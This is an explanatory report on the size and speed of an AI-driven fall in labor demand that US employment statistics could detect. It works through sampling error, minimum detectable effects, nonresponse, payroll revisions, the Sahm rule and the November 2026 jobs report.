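# How Large an AI Labor Shock Official Statistics Could Detect, and How Quickly

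## What it means to detect a labor shock in official statistics

Governments track employment by interviewing households, surveying employers and tabulating the records that employers file for tax and insurance purposes. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does most of this work, and its monthly jobs report includes the unemployment rate and the number of jobs gained or lost. These statistics do not show whether software now does a task that a person used to do, so an AI labor shock, meaning a fall in demand for human work caused by AI, can appear in them only indirectly, as a change in a number that many other things also affect. How large that change must be to be detected, and how soon it could be, depends on how each source works.

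### The main sources

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households. The payroll job count comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES), a monthly survey of employers. BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* explains that the CPS counts each person once and includes the self-employed, while the CES counts jobs, so it counts a person with two employers twice and leaves out freelancers.

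Two slower sources fill some of the gaps. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey asks employers which occupations their staff work in. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* describes its design. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) is a near-complete count of jobs from employers' unemployment-insurance filings. BLS's *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages Questions and Answers* gives the details.

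| Source | What it counts | Sample | Frequency | Delay | Occupation? | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | People aged 16 and over: employed, unemployed or outside the labor force | About 60,000 eligible households | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yes, with few respondents in each | Seasonal adjustment only, at year's end |
| CES | Nonfarm payroll jobs, hours and earnings | About 119,000 businesses and agencies (622,000 worksites) | Monthly | About 3 weeks | No | Twice in the next two months, then yearly |
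| OEWS | Wage and salary jobs, and pay, in about 830 occupations | About 1.1 million establishments over three years | Yearly | About a year for the May 2025 estimates | Yes | Each release pools the latest three years |
| QCEW | Jobs under unemployment insurance, about 95 percent of civilian wage and salary jobs | Near-complete count | Quarterly, with monthly job counts | Up to 6 months after the quarter | No | Preliminary, then final; changes usually minor |

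No source in the table combines speed, precision and occupational detail. The CPS comes closest, but its sample leaves few respondents in each group once an analyst divides it up. According to BLS's *Current Population Survey*, a 2018 handbook chapter, each person in the sample represents about 2,500 people. An occupation with 250,000 workers would then have about 100 respondents in a month.

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, surveys several narrower sources that also matter. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) estimates monthly openings, hires and separations by industry from roughly 16,000 establishments. Weekly unemployment-insurance claims are faster than any source in the table. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal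 Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program links workers to successive employers, but its data lag by four to six months and don't include occupation.

### Chance, revision and cause

When one of these numbers changes, an observer looking for an AI labor shock has to ask whether the change is larger than chance would produce, whether it will remain after the data are revised, and whether AI caused it.

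A monthly jobs figure can fall well short of forecasts and still be within the margin of error of them. The jobs report of December 4, 2026 showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). BLS's margin of error for a monthly payroll change is about 122,000 jobs either way, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the expected gain.

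The same report lowered the earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. BLS publishes its first estimate before all the sampled employers have replied, revises it as more replies arrive, and realigns the series with the tax records once a year. These revisions can shrink a fall that first looked too large to be chance, or reveal one that nobody had noticed.

Identifying the cause of a job loss is harder than detecting the loss. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of a technology sector that has lost 57,000 jobs in a year, which does not necessarily mean that coding agents displaced 57,000 software developers. AI can also add jobs, and a payroll total shows only the net of those gains and any losses elsewhere. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes part of that month's gain of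 13,000 manufacturing jobs to investment in AI.

A labor shock is easiest to attribute to a cause when it is large and sudden. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this in a March 2026 study of AI and jobs with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment jumped so fast that there were few other plausible explanations. According to the study, AI will probably look more like the internet or trade with China, whose effects on employment economists still dispute. Beech concluded that federal data as of August 2026 could not yet show conclusively whether AI was driving changes in the labor market.

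### Standard errors, false alarms and power

Only the question of chance has a standard mathematical answer. A survey reaches only some households or employers, so its estimate differs from the true value by an amount that depends on which ones happen to be sampled. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. An estimate has about a 90 percent chance of being within 1.6 standard errors of the true value, so the 122,000-job margin on payrolls corresponds to a standard error of about 75,000 jobs.

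A confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus such a margin. The 90 percent describes the method rather than any single interval. BLS's *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates* explains that if BLS drew its sample many times, about 90 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.

One way a test can go wrong is to show a change when none has occurred. Analysts choose how often they will tolerate such false alarms, and J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of social programs, gives 5 percent as the typical choice. BLS's 90 percent intervals amount to accepting 10 percent. Running more tests produces more false alarms. An analyst who checked all 830 or so OEWS occupations at the 5 percent level should expect about 40 "significant" changes even if nothing had happened in any of them.

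The test can also miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of that size.

Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, combined the two risks in one number, the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of finding. The derivation takes two steps. Suppose first that the true effect is zero. Estimates then scatter around zero in a bell curve, and only 5 percent of them fall more than 1.96 standard errors away on either side. That is the critical value, the cutoff beyond which the analyst declares an effect. Now suppose that the effect is real. The bell curve keeps its width, but its center moves from zero to the true effect. For 80 percent of the estimates to clear the cutoff, the center has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond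 it, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. This 0.84 is the power value. Adding the two distances gives

minimum detectable effect = (critical value + power value) × standard error = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error.

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates who trained for occupations that AI might affect and 1,000 who trained for other work, and that 80 percent of each group would normally have a job. The standard error of each employment rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √2 times as large, or 1.79 points. The formula multiplies this by 2.8, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 5 points. AI would have to lower employment in the affected group from 80 to 75 percent for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting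 the drop.

If the true loss were half that size, the survey would detect it only about 29 percent of the time. Lowering the minimum detectable effect to 2.5 points would require 4,000 graduates in each group, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

The minimum detectable effect describes a study's design, not its result. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* corrects the common mistake of using it to judge whether an estimate is significant. (MDRC, a social policy research organization, uses a multiple of 2.83; the difference is immaterial.) An estimate needs to exceed only 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so in the graduate survey an estimated loss of 4 points would pass the test even though it is below 5. But the survey would not reliably produce a significant estimate if the true loss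 were that small.

Bloom favored a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction and lowers the multiple to 2.49. He reasoned that funders of a training program need to know whether it works, and will drop it whether it is useless or harmful. This reasoning applies less well to AI, which could raise employment in some of the occupations it affects. An observer would want to detect those increases too, so the two-sided multiple of 2.8 is the better default.

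Either multiple is a minimum, because the formula covers only sampling error. Households that refuse to answer and employers that report incorrectly add errors that a larger sample does not remove. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by Manning and Mance of the BLS, reports that the payroll survey has had lower response rates in the 2020s than before. About a third of the establishments sampled for the OEWS do not respond.

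### The forms a shock can take

Whether a source can detect a shock also depends on how employers respond, and layoffs are the easiest response to detect. The CPS counts people as unemployed if they did not work in the survey week, were available to work and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks (those who expect their employer to recall them need not have looked). JOLTS records the separation. Unemployment insurance claims may rise within a week or so, though contractors usually cannot file them and, in some years, most unemployed people did not apply. Larger employers must also give advance notice of mass layoffs, but they send those notices to state and local governments, not to a federal agency.

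Jobs that employers never offer are harder to detect than layoffs, since nobody files a claim and no separation occurs. JOLTS would show fewer hires and the payroll count would grow more slowly, but neither would show which occupations had stopped recruiting. In the CPS, many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation to record, as Anthropic's study points out, so analysts cannot match them to the occupation that stopped hiring. Online job postings do include occupational detail, but some are "ghost" postings that the employer never means to fill. Beech cites a 2024 analysis that put these at between 18 and 22 percent of listings.

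Shorter hours barely change the headline figures, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. An employee whose week falls from 40 hours to 15 does not affect the unemployment rate. The CPS distinguishes full-time from part-time workers, and the CES publishes hours by industry. The QCEW records total wages but not hours, so a shorter week looks the same as a pay cut in its data.

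Lower pay can appear in CES hourly earnings by industry, much later in OEWS wages by occupation, or in LEHD, which can track a worker's earnings across employers. Average wages can be misleading because if firms stop hiring juniors, the average rises even though no one gets a raise.

The last possibility is that people give up and leave the labor force, which can make the unemployment rate fall. In November 2026 the rate fell by a tenth of a point, to 4.0 percent, while the labor force shrank by about 178,000. The CPS captures such exits in its participation rate. It also counts as "discouraged" those who want a job, are available and have searched in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there are no jobs to find. The employer surveys cannot trace these people. Even in the CPS, a smaller labor force does not by itself show why people left. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High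 Frequency Economics, who called the same report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, the economy was at full employment and had run short of people to hire.

Most official employment statistics cover independent contractors poorly. The CES, OEWS and QCEW omit the self-employed, and the CPS counts freelancers as employed even after they have lost most of their commissions, as long as they still have some work. Tax filings show contractors' income, but researchers may wait a year or more for them.

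### What AI exposure scores measure

None of the sources in the table records whether a worker, or the worker's employer, uses AI. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI use but does not link the answers to data on their workers. As a substitute, researchers give each occupation an AI exposure score from outside these sources and compare workers in high-scoring occupations with workers in low-scoring ones.

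*GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is the source of the best-known scores. It uses a federal database that breaks each occupation into tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. The score measures whether AI could technically speed up the work, not whether anyone has adopted AI for it or whether faster work leads an employer to want fewer people or more output.

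Theoretical exposure to AI can differ widely from actual use. Authorizing drug refills has a full theoretical exposure score of 1, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Across computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. Anthropic calls the second figure observed exposure. It counts a feasible task only if the task appeared often enough in work-related Claude traffic, and it gives full weight to tasks Claude did by itself and half weight to tasks where Claude assisted a person. This measure is closer to actual use, but it reflects one company's customers and still assigns the same score to everyone in an occupation, including people whose employers have never bought an AI product.

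The choice of score can change who counts as exposed. Brookings notes in a 2026 review of the research that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

A score that counts many unaffected workers as exposed also makes a shock harder to detect. Suppose AI has changed the work of only a fifth of the exposed graduates in the survey above. The minimum detectable effect for the whole group is still 5 points, so employment among the affected fifth would have to fall by 25 points for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

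## The unemployment rate: sampling error and how displaced workers pass through it

The unemployment rate does not depend on exposure scores, so researchers can use it without deciding in advance which jobs AI affects. But a displaced worker raises the rate only while unemployed, and the total rise must exceed the CPS's sampling error to be distinguishable from noise.

### The survey behind the rate

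The Census Bureau conducts the CPS for BLS. It interviews each household for four months in a row and, after an eight-month break, for four more. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, a new panel making up about one-eighth of the sample enters each month as another retires, and three-quarters of the households in one month were also in the sample the month before. This overlap makes estimates of monthly changes more precise. If the sample includes too many unemployed people one month, it will probably include too many the next, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of the error. The overlap falls to half over two months and a quarter over three.

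The sample contains 60,000 eligible households, the same number as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent since then, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The response rate has also fallen, from 90 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in February 2020 and below 70 percent in 2024, according to Miller and Pitts's *More than Missing Data* (2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

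One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 responses can therefore move the national unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. An occupation with 250,000 workers would now have about 70 respondents, compared with about 100 at the 2018 ratio.

### How large a change has to be

With each jobs report, BLS publishes the smallest change in the unemployment rate that would be statistically significant at the 90 percent level. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) compared this threshold in February 2022 and June 2025, two months with similar unemployment and participation rates. Between those months, the response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 percent, and the threshold for a monthly change rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points.

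The St. Louis Fed attributed the rise to lower response, but response probably explains less than half of it. The fall in the response rate from 73.7 to 67.4 percent means about 8.5 percent fewer interviews. Because the standard error varies inversely with the square root of the sample size, that should raise the threshold by only about 5 percent, to 0.19 points. BLS figures for the autumn of 2025 are consistent with this smaller effect. The response rate fell by almost 5 points from September to November, and BLS estimated that this raised the standard error by 4 percent. The slightly higher unemployment rate in June 2025 and rounding may account for some of the rest. Persuading more households to answer would therefore probably recover only part of the lost precision.

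The threshold of 0.21 points is 1.645 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 0.13 points. Adding the power value of 0.84 gives

minimum detectable change = (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.128 ≈ 0.32 percentage points.

This accepts BLS's 10 percent rate of false alarms. With the more usual 5 percent, the answer would be 0.36 points.

Converting percentage points into people requires the size of the labor force. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which collects BLS figures automatically, lists 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, gives the unrounded unemployment rate as 4.03 percent. These figures imply a labor force of about 171 million, so 0.32 points is about 550,000 people. If unemployment rose by that many people in one month, the CPS would have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant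 rise. A rise of 360,000, equal to the 0.21-point threshold, would show up as significant only about half the time. The unrounded rate fell 0.11 points in November 2026, well within the range that sampling error could produce.

The St. Louis Fed found that a move of at least 0.3 points in the same direction over three months is outside the margin of error and is much stronger evidence of a real shift than a single month's change. Between January 2022 and September 2025, it identified a significant fall in early 2022 and significant rises in October 2023, June and July 2024, and September 2025. At the 90 percent level, chance alone would produce a significant rise in about one month in twenty, or roughly two over that period, so the test alone does not show that all of these rises were real. Better evidence that they were real is that each coincided with a visible shift in the level of unemployment.

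If 0.3 points is the cutoff for a three-month change, the minimum detectable change is about 0.45 points, or 775,000 people. That is more than the one-month figure because samples three months apart share fewer households. But a persistent shock has three months to accumulate, so the longer comparison is often more likely to detect it.

### The missing month and the households that do not answer

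The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Census Bureau never conducted the October survey. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department would not publish an unemployment rate.

The gap also made the November figure less precise. A quarter of the November households were answering for the first time, twice the usual share, because the October newcomers had missed their first interview. The response rate fell to 64.0 percent, the lowest on record. With no October figure, BLS had to compare November with September, and the longer interval raised the standard error by 12 percent. Changes to the statistical weighting added 6 percent and low response added 4 percent. The threshold rose to 0.26 points, so by the same formula, a shock that began in October 2025 would have had to add about 670,000 unemployed people by November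 for the CPS to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

BLS returned to its usual weighting in December, but the shutdown may have affected response rates for longer. Miller and Pitts followed the households that entered the survey after the shutdown and found that 12 of the 13 response rates they could observe were below the earlier trend, though not all of the gaps were statistically significant. The overall rate still looked normal by February 2026 because households that had joined before the shutdown were responding at higher rates than expected. The last of those households leave the sample by January 2027. If the newer households keep responding at lower rates, the overall response rate will then fall further below its trend.

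Nonresponse can also bias the rate. Miller and Pitts cite a 2021 study by Cai and Baker, which found that people who reported being unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. This would make the published unemployment rate too low and undercount the people an AI labor shock had affected.

Most estimates of the bias are small, however. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott (2022), in *How Does the Dramatic Rise of CPS Nonresponse Impact Labor Market Indicators?*, inferred what households would have said in a missed interview from their answers before and after it. They found that rising refusals had little effect on the unemployment rate but lowered measured labor force participation. A rise in refusals could therefore look like displaced workers giving up their job search. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office,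 reviewed several such studies and also found limited bias, but none of the studies covered the years after 2021.

Nonresponse has risen much more in Britain, where the response rate of the Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the CPS, fell to about 17 percent in the third quarter of 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's headline estimates, including the unemployment rate, until February 2024. If the CPS had the same response rate with its present sample, the threshold for a monthly change would roughly double, to about 0.41 points.

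### Sample size and funding

BLS has kept the sample the same size since these problems began. In 2024 its commissioner warned that budget pressure might force it to cut 5,000 households. The American Economic Association (2024) objected that the survey was already close to missing its precision target, and BLS later withdrew the plan, according to the Daily Herald.

But BLS did relax its precision target. GAO reports that BLS used to require the survey to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant, and that it raised this threshold to 0.3 points in April 2025. The survey is still more precise than the new target requires. If its precision fell to that limit, the minimum detectable monthly change would be 0.45 points, or about 775,000 people.

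Lowering the threshold from 0.21 back to 0.18 points would take about 36 percent more completed interviews. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the appropriations committees requested $10 million for a larger CPS sample and $20 million to modernize the survey, citing AI's effect on jobs as one reason. The administration proposed cutting BLS's total funding from $708.5 million in fiscal 2026 to $668.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to BLS's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, which also shows staff falling from 2,019 in 2025 to 1,773 in 2026. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reports in its *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the House bill would provide $716.5 million, but expected the fiscal year to begin under temporary funding.

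The main planned improvement is to let households answer online. BLS and the Census Bureau were still working on this in October 2026, when Brookings' *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) brought them together with data users. GAO reports that the agencies plan to introduce online response in 2027 but that funding constraints may delay it.

People may answer a question about job search differently online than to an interviewer, which could change the measured unemployment rate and be mistaken for a labor shock. BLS therefore wants to run a parallel survey of 40,000 eligible households for about 18 months before the switch to online responses, as part of a plan costing about $60 million a year. With two months of data, the comparison could detect a difference of 0.25 points between the two surveys, but a smaller difference could take longer to detect.

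### From lost jobs to unemployed people

The 550,000 figure measures the increase in people unemployed at one time, not the number of jobs lost. Many people who lose a job have found another, or stopped looking, by the Census Bureau's next survey. People enter and leave unemployment every month, so a large number can pass through it without raising the level much.

Suppose that AI sends *d* extra people into unemployment each month, and that each unemployed person has a probability *f* of leaving it in a given month. After the first month there are *d* extra unemployed people. A month later, *d*(1 − *f*) of them remain and another *d* have arrived. After *n* months the total is

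extra unemployed = *d* × [1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ] / *f*.

As *n* grows, (1 − *f*)ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches *d*/*f*. At that level, as many people leave unemployment each month as enter it, so unemployment stops rising even though the job losses continue. One calculation in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) similarly assumes a constant inflow and no return to unemployment for those who leave it.

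The result depends heavily on *f*. The calculations here use *f* = 0.45, which assumes people leave unemployment either by finding a job or by giving up the search, and *f* = 0.24, which assumes they leave only by finding a job.

Data on how long people have been unemployed offer a rough check on *f*. If everyone had the same chance of leaving unemployment, the median time unemployed so far would be about 5 weeks with *f* = 0.45, or about 11 weeks with *f* = 0.24. Berger reports a median of 12.2 weeks in November 2026, which is closer to the slower rate. But a minority who stay unemployed for a very long time can raise the median, so newly displaced workers may leave unemployment sooner than it suggests.

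The table shows the expected rise in the unemployment rate for three sizes of shock, assuming the labor force stays at 171 million. The last column uses the approximate minimum detectable change over three months, 0.45 points, as the threshold for longer periods too. For the first month alone, the threshold is 0.32 points.

| Extra people entering unemployment each month | Monthly exit probability | Rise after 1 month (points) | Rise after 3 months (points) | Eventual rise (points) | When the CPS would probably detect it |
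|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | Never |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | Never |
| 250,000 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Never reliably |
| 250,000 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.61 | Month 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 1.30 | Month 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.37 | 2.43 | Month 1 |

A shock of a million people a month would be obvious in the first survey after it began. The CPS covers one week a month and BLS publishes the results about three weeks later, so the public would know within about two months.

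If 250,000 people a month lost their jobs, whether the unemployment rate showed it would depend on how quickly people leave unemployment. With the slower exit rate, the rise in unemployment would reach the yardstick in the fifth month, after 1.25 million people had lost their jobs. With the faster exit rate, the unemployment rate would level off 0.32 points higher, and a comparison of one month before the shock with one month after would find a significant rise only slightly more than half the time. At 100,000 a month, 1.2 million people would lose their jobs in a year, and the unemployment rate would probably not show it. An analyst who averaged several months before the shock and several months after could detect smaller rises than the table implies, if nothing else had changed unemployment in the meantime.

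Other conditions have usually changed too. According to Berger, the unemployment rate fell by 0.27 points in the six months to November 2026. If AI had added 250,000 people a month to unemployment during a period with the same underlying decline, the rate would have risen by a net 0.05 points or so, assuming the faster exit rate. The published rate would have looked flat, and only someone who knew that unemployment should have been falling could have seen the shock.

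### Longer searches and people who stop looking

Displaced workers might take longer than others to find a job, especially if AI had reduced demand for the same skills at every employer. If only 10 percent of them left unemployment each month, a flow of 250,000 a month would eventually raise the rate by almost 1.5 points instead of 0.61. But the rise in the first month would still be 0.15 points, and the CPS would probably detect it only one month sooner, in the fourth month rather than the fifth.

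The published figures on duration are a poor guide to whether this is happening, because the median can rise even when people aren't taking longer to find work. It reached a five-year high of 12.2 weeks because there were fewer recent job losers to pull it down. Berger points out that the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more had barely changed over the year, while the number unemployed for a shorter time had fallen.

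Displaced workers who stop looking for work can outnumber those still counted as unemployed. Suppose again that 250,000 workers lose their jobs each month, and that each month 24 percent of the displaced workers who are still unemployed find jobs and another 21 percent leave the labor force. After a year, 3 million people have lost their jobs. About 1.3 million of them have found new ones, 1.1 million have left the labor force, and only about 560,000 are unemployed. The unemployment rate is up by about a third of a percentage point, even though nearly 1.7 million of the displaced workers have no job.

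In this example, the labor force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, would fall by about 0.4 points. An observer would have to separate that fall from the effect of changes in the population estimates BLS uses to weight the survey. BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* shows that the January 2026 update alone lowered the participation rate by 0.4 points and removed 1.4 million people from the measured labor force. BLS does not revise the earlier official figures to match, so they show the labor force shrinking by a million over the past year, as Rainey reported, while BLS's adjusted series shows it growing by 337,000.

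Displaced workers who leave the labor force without looking for work are not counted as unemployed. If half of the 250,000 did this, the unemployment rate would eventually rise by at most 0.30 percentage points, even with the slower exit rate.

AI could also raise unemployment without causing layoffs, by slowing hiring. With 6.9 million people unemployed and a monthly exit probability of 45 percent, about 3.1 million people leave unemployment each month and about as many enter it. If employers hired less and the exit probability for everyone fell to just under 42 percent, unemployment would eventually rise by about 550,000, as much as it would from 250,000 extra job losses a month. The unemployment rate alone cannot distinguish slower hiring from extra job losses, but the monthly flows between unemployment and employment could, because only slower hiring lowers the job-finding rate.

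### Recession rules as alarms

The Sahm rule is the best-known automatic alarm based on the unemployment rate. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for stimulus payments in a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate of the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. A rise of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has probably begun.

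Sampling error alone would rarely move a three-month average by half a point, but averaging also makes the rule slow and insensitive. If unemployment had otherwise been stable, a shock of a million people a month would trigger the rule in the second or third month. With an exit probability of 0.24, a shock of 250,000 a month would trigger it in the eighth month, after 2 million people had lost their jobs. With an exit probability of 0.45, the same shock would never trigger it. A shock of 100,000 a month would not trigger it at either exit probability.

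The rule also gave a false alarm with the July 2024 jobs report, which put the indicator at 0.53 points, above the trigger. No recession followed. The increase in unemployment was probably real, since the St. Louis Fed found a significant three-month rise then. Much of it seems to have come from people entering the labor force faster than employers hired them, rather than from the mass layoffs that mark the start of a recession.

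Economists count that kind of signal as a false alarm because they judge the Sahm rule by whether a recession follows. But AI could raise unemployment while output kept growing, in which case the rule would have correctly detected a weaker labor market. There is no earlier AI shock on which to test the rule's accuracy. A more sensitive rule would not solve the problem, because it would respond to more of the ordinary changes in unemployment. The St. Louis Fed's test, with its cutoff of about 0.3 points over three months, found three separate episodes of rising unemployment in the two years to September 2025.

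A gradual shock could raise unemployment indefinitely and never trigger the Sahm rule. If AI raised the unemployment rate by a steady 0.4 points a year, the latest three-month average would never be 0.5 points above the lowest of the previous 12 months. After five years the rate would be 2 points higher, with about 3.4 million more people unemployed.

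## Monthly payroll counts and their revisions

The payroll count from the CES falls when an employer eliminates a job, even if the displaced worker stops searching and is no longer counted as unemployed. It is also more precise than the household survey. According to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, a monthly change in employment must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, but only about 122,000 in the payroll survey. But that threshold covers only sampling error, and in two of the last three years other errors have been much larger.

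### How BLS builds the count

Each month BLS asks the employers in its sample how many people they paid for the pay period that includes the 12th. These employers account for about 26 percent of payroll jobs, and answering is voluntary in most states.

*Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker 2026) describes how BLS turns the replies into a national total. Within each narrow industry, BLS calculates how fast combined employment grew at the employers that replied in both the current and the previous month. It applies that growth rate to its previous estimate for the industry. If the previous estimate was 500,000 jobs and employment at those employers grew by 0.2 percent, the new estimate is 501,000. Because each estimate builds on the last, errors accumulate until BLS corrects the level.

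BLS then adds an allowance for firms that have opened or closed, and adjusts for seasonal patterns. The seasonal adjustment is often much larger than the adjusted change in payrolls. In October 2026, payrolls rose by 1,023,000 before seasonal adjustment, according to BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, and by 165,000 after it.

From 2020 to 2023, BLS had collected an average of 68 percent of replies by the first estimate, 89 percent by the second and 93 percent by the third (Maxfield 2025, *Ensuring the Quality of U.S. Statistics*, a BLS presentation). Late replies and recalculated seasonal factors lead BLS to revise each month's count twice. According to Allard and Krantz-Kent (2022), in *Measuring Employment and Unemployment*, each revision has averaged 33,000 jobs since 2003, ignoring direction.

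Revisions to single months can be larger. In *The Employment Situation* for August 2026, BLS put that month's gain at 162,000. It revised the figure to 133,000 a month later and to 186,000 the month after that. For December 2025, BLS first reported a gain of 50,000, then revised it to a gain of 48,000 and then to a loss of 17,000, according to Trading Economics' *US Economy Loses 92K Jobs in February* (2026).

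### The smallest loss the survey could detect

BLS's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* gives the standard error of the monthly change as 74,335 jobs. With the same 10 percent rate of false alarms as for the unemployment rate,

minimum detectable loss = (1.645 + 0.84) × 74,335 ≈ 185,000 jobs.

For longer periods, BLS's *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* (2026) gives margins of error at the 90 percent confidence level. Dividing each margin by 1.645 gives the standard error, which the same formula converts into the smallest detectable loss.

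| Period | 90 percent margin | Standard error | Smallest detectable loss | The same, per month | With 5 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | ±122,300 | 74,000 | 185,000 | 185,000 | 208,000 |
| 3 months | ±168,900 | 103,000 | 255,000 | 85,000 | 287,000 |
| 6 months | ±215,200 | 131,000 | 325,000 | 54,000 | 366,000 |
| 12 months | ±280,800 | 171,000 | 424,000 | 35,000 | 478,000 |

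The margin grows more slowly than the length of the period, so a small but steady loss becomes easier to detect over time. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs each month, a shock that the unemployment rate would probably never show. Suppose also, as before, that each month 24 percent of the displaced workers who are still unemployed find another job and 21 percent leave the labor force. After six months, 600,000 people have lost their jobs and about 395,000 of them have not found another. That is more than the 325,000 margin in the table, so the payroll survey would probably detect the shock within half a year if sampling error were the only problem.

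This assumes the observer knows how many jobs employers would have added without the shock. In the 12 months before October 2026, payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month. If AI removed 85,000 jobs a month from that trend for three months, BLS would on average report a net loss of about 111,000 over the three months, which is within the margin of error around zero. An observer could instead compare the three months with an earlier three-month period, but the earlier figure has its own sampling error. If the two errors are independent, the smallest detectable loss rises from 255,000 to about 360,000.

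### The November 2026 report

The first estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000 jobs, 96,000 below the forecast gain of 90,000. First estimates are less precise than later ones, and Maxfield gives their standard error as about 82,000. If the true gain had been exactly 90,000, the survey would have produced a first estimate this low about one time in eight.

A first estimate has a margin of 134,000, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 230,000 below the forecast to 38,000 above it. The miss could therefore have been chance, but an observer could not have ruled out a large shock on the day of the report.

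A real shortfall would also have been weak evidence about AI. Forecasters predict from recent hiring, which already reflects any steady effect of AI, so a shortfall would at most suggest that something had changed in November. The industry figures did not suggest an AI effect either. Rainey reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Both falls were within sampling error, and neither sector consists mainly of the office work that scores highest for AI exposure.

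The downward revision of 78,000 for September and October made the slowdown look worse. BLS had previously reported gains of 60,000 and 165,000 for those months. After the revision, gains averaged 47,000 a month in the three months to November, compared with 137,000 in the three months to October. Most of the drop occurred because a weak November replaced a strong August in the average. The new pace was close to the average of 48,000 a month over the 12 months before October.

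The revision was not unusual either. Two average revisions in the same direction would total 66,000, and a month earlier BLS had raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000.

BLS will publish its second estimate for November in January 2027. The additional replies should reduce the margin of error only from about 134,000 to 120,000. An average revision would change the estimate to either a loss of 39,000 or a gain of 27,000, which would resolve little of the uncertainty. Data for later months will be more informative. If payrolls fell 96,000 short of their normal growth in each of November, December and January, the total shortfall would be 288,000, which is above the 255,000 threshold at which the survey could probably detect it. The January figures are due in February.

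Even a fall in payrolls larger than sampling error may have nothing to do with AI. BLS's first estimate for February 2026 was a loss of 92,000 jobs, partly because of a strike in health care. Workers on strike for the whole pay period do not count as employed. The first estimate for July was a loss of 23,000, which American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) attributes largely to a quirk in the seasonal adjustment for public school teachers. Weak payroll growth can also coincide with low unemployment if the labor force is barely growing.

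### The yearly correction to tax records

Once a year, BLS replaces the survey's estimate for March with a count based on the QCEW, supplemented by other records for the roughly 3 percent of jobs the QCEW does not cover. The difference between the estimate and the count, called the benchmark revision, approximates the survey's total error, although the tax records behind the QCEW contain errors too.

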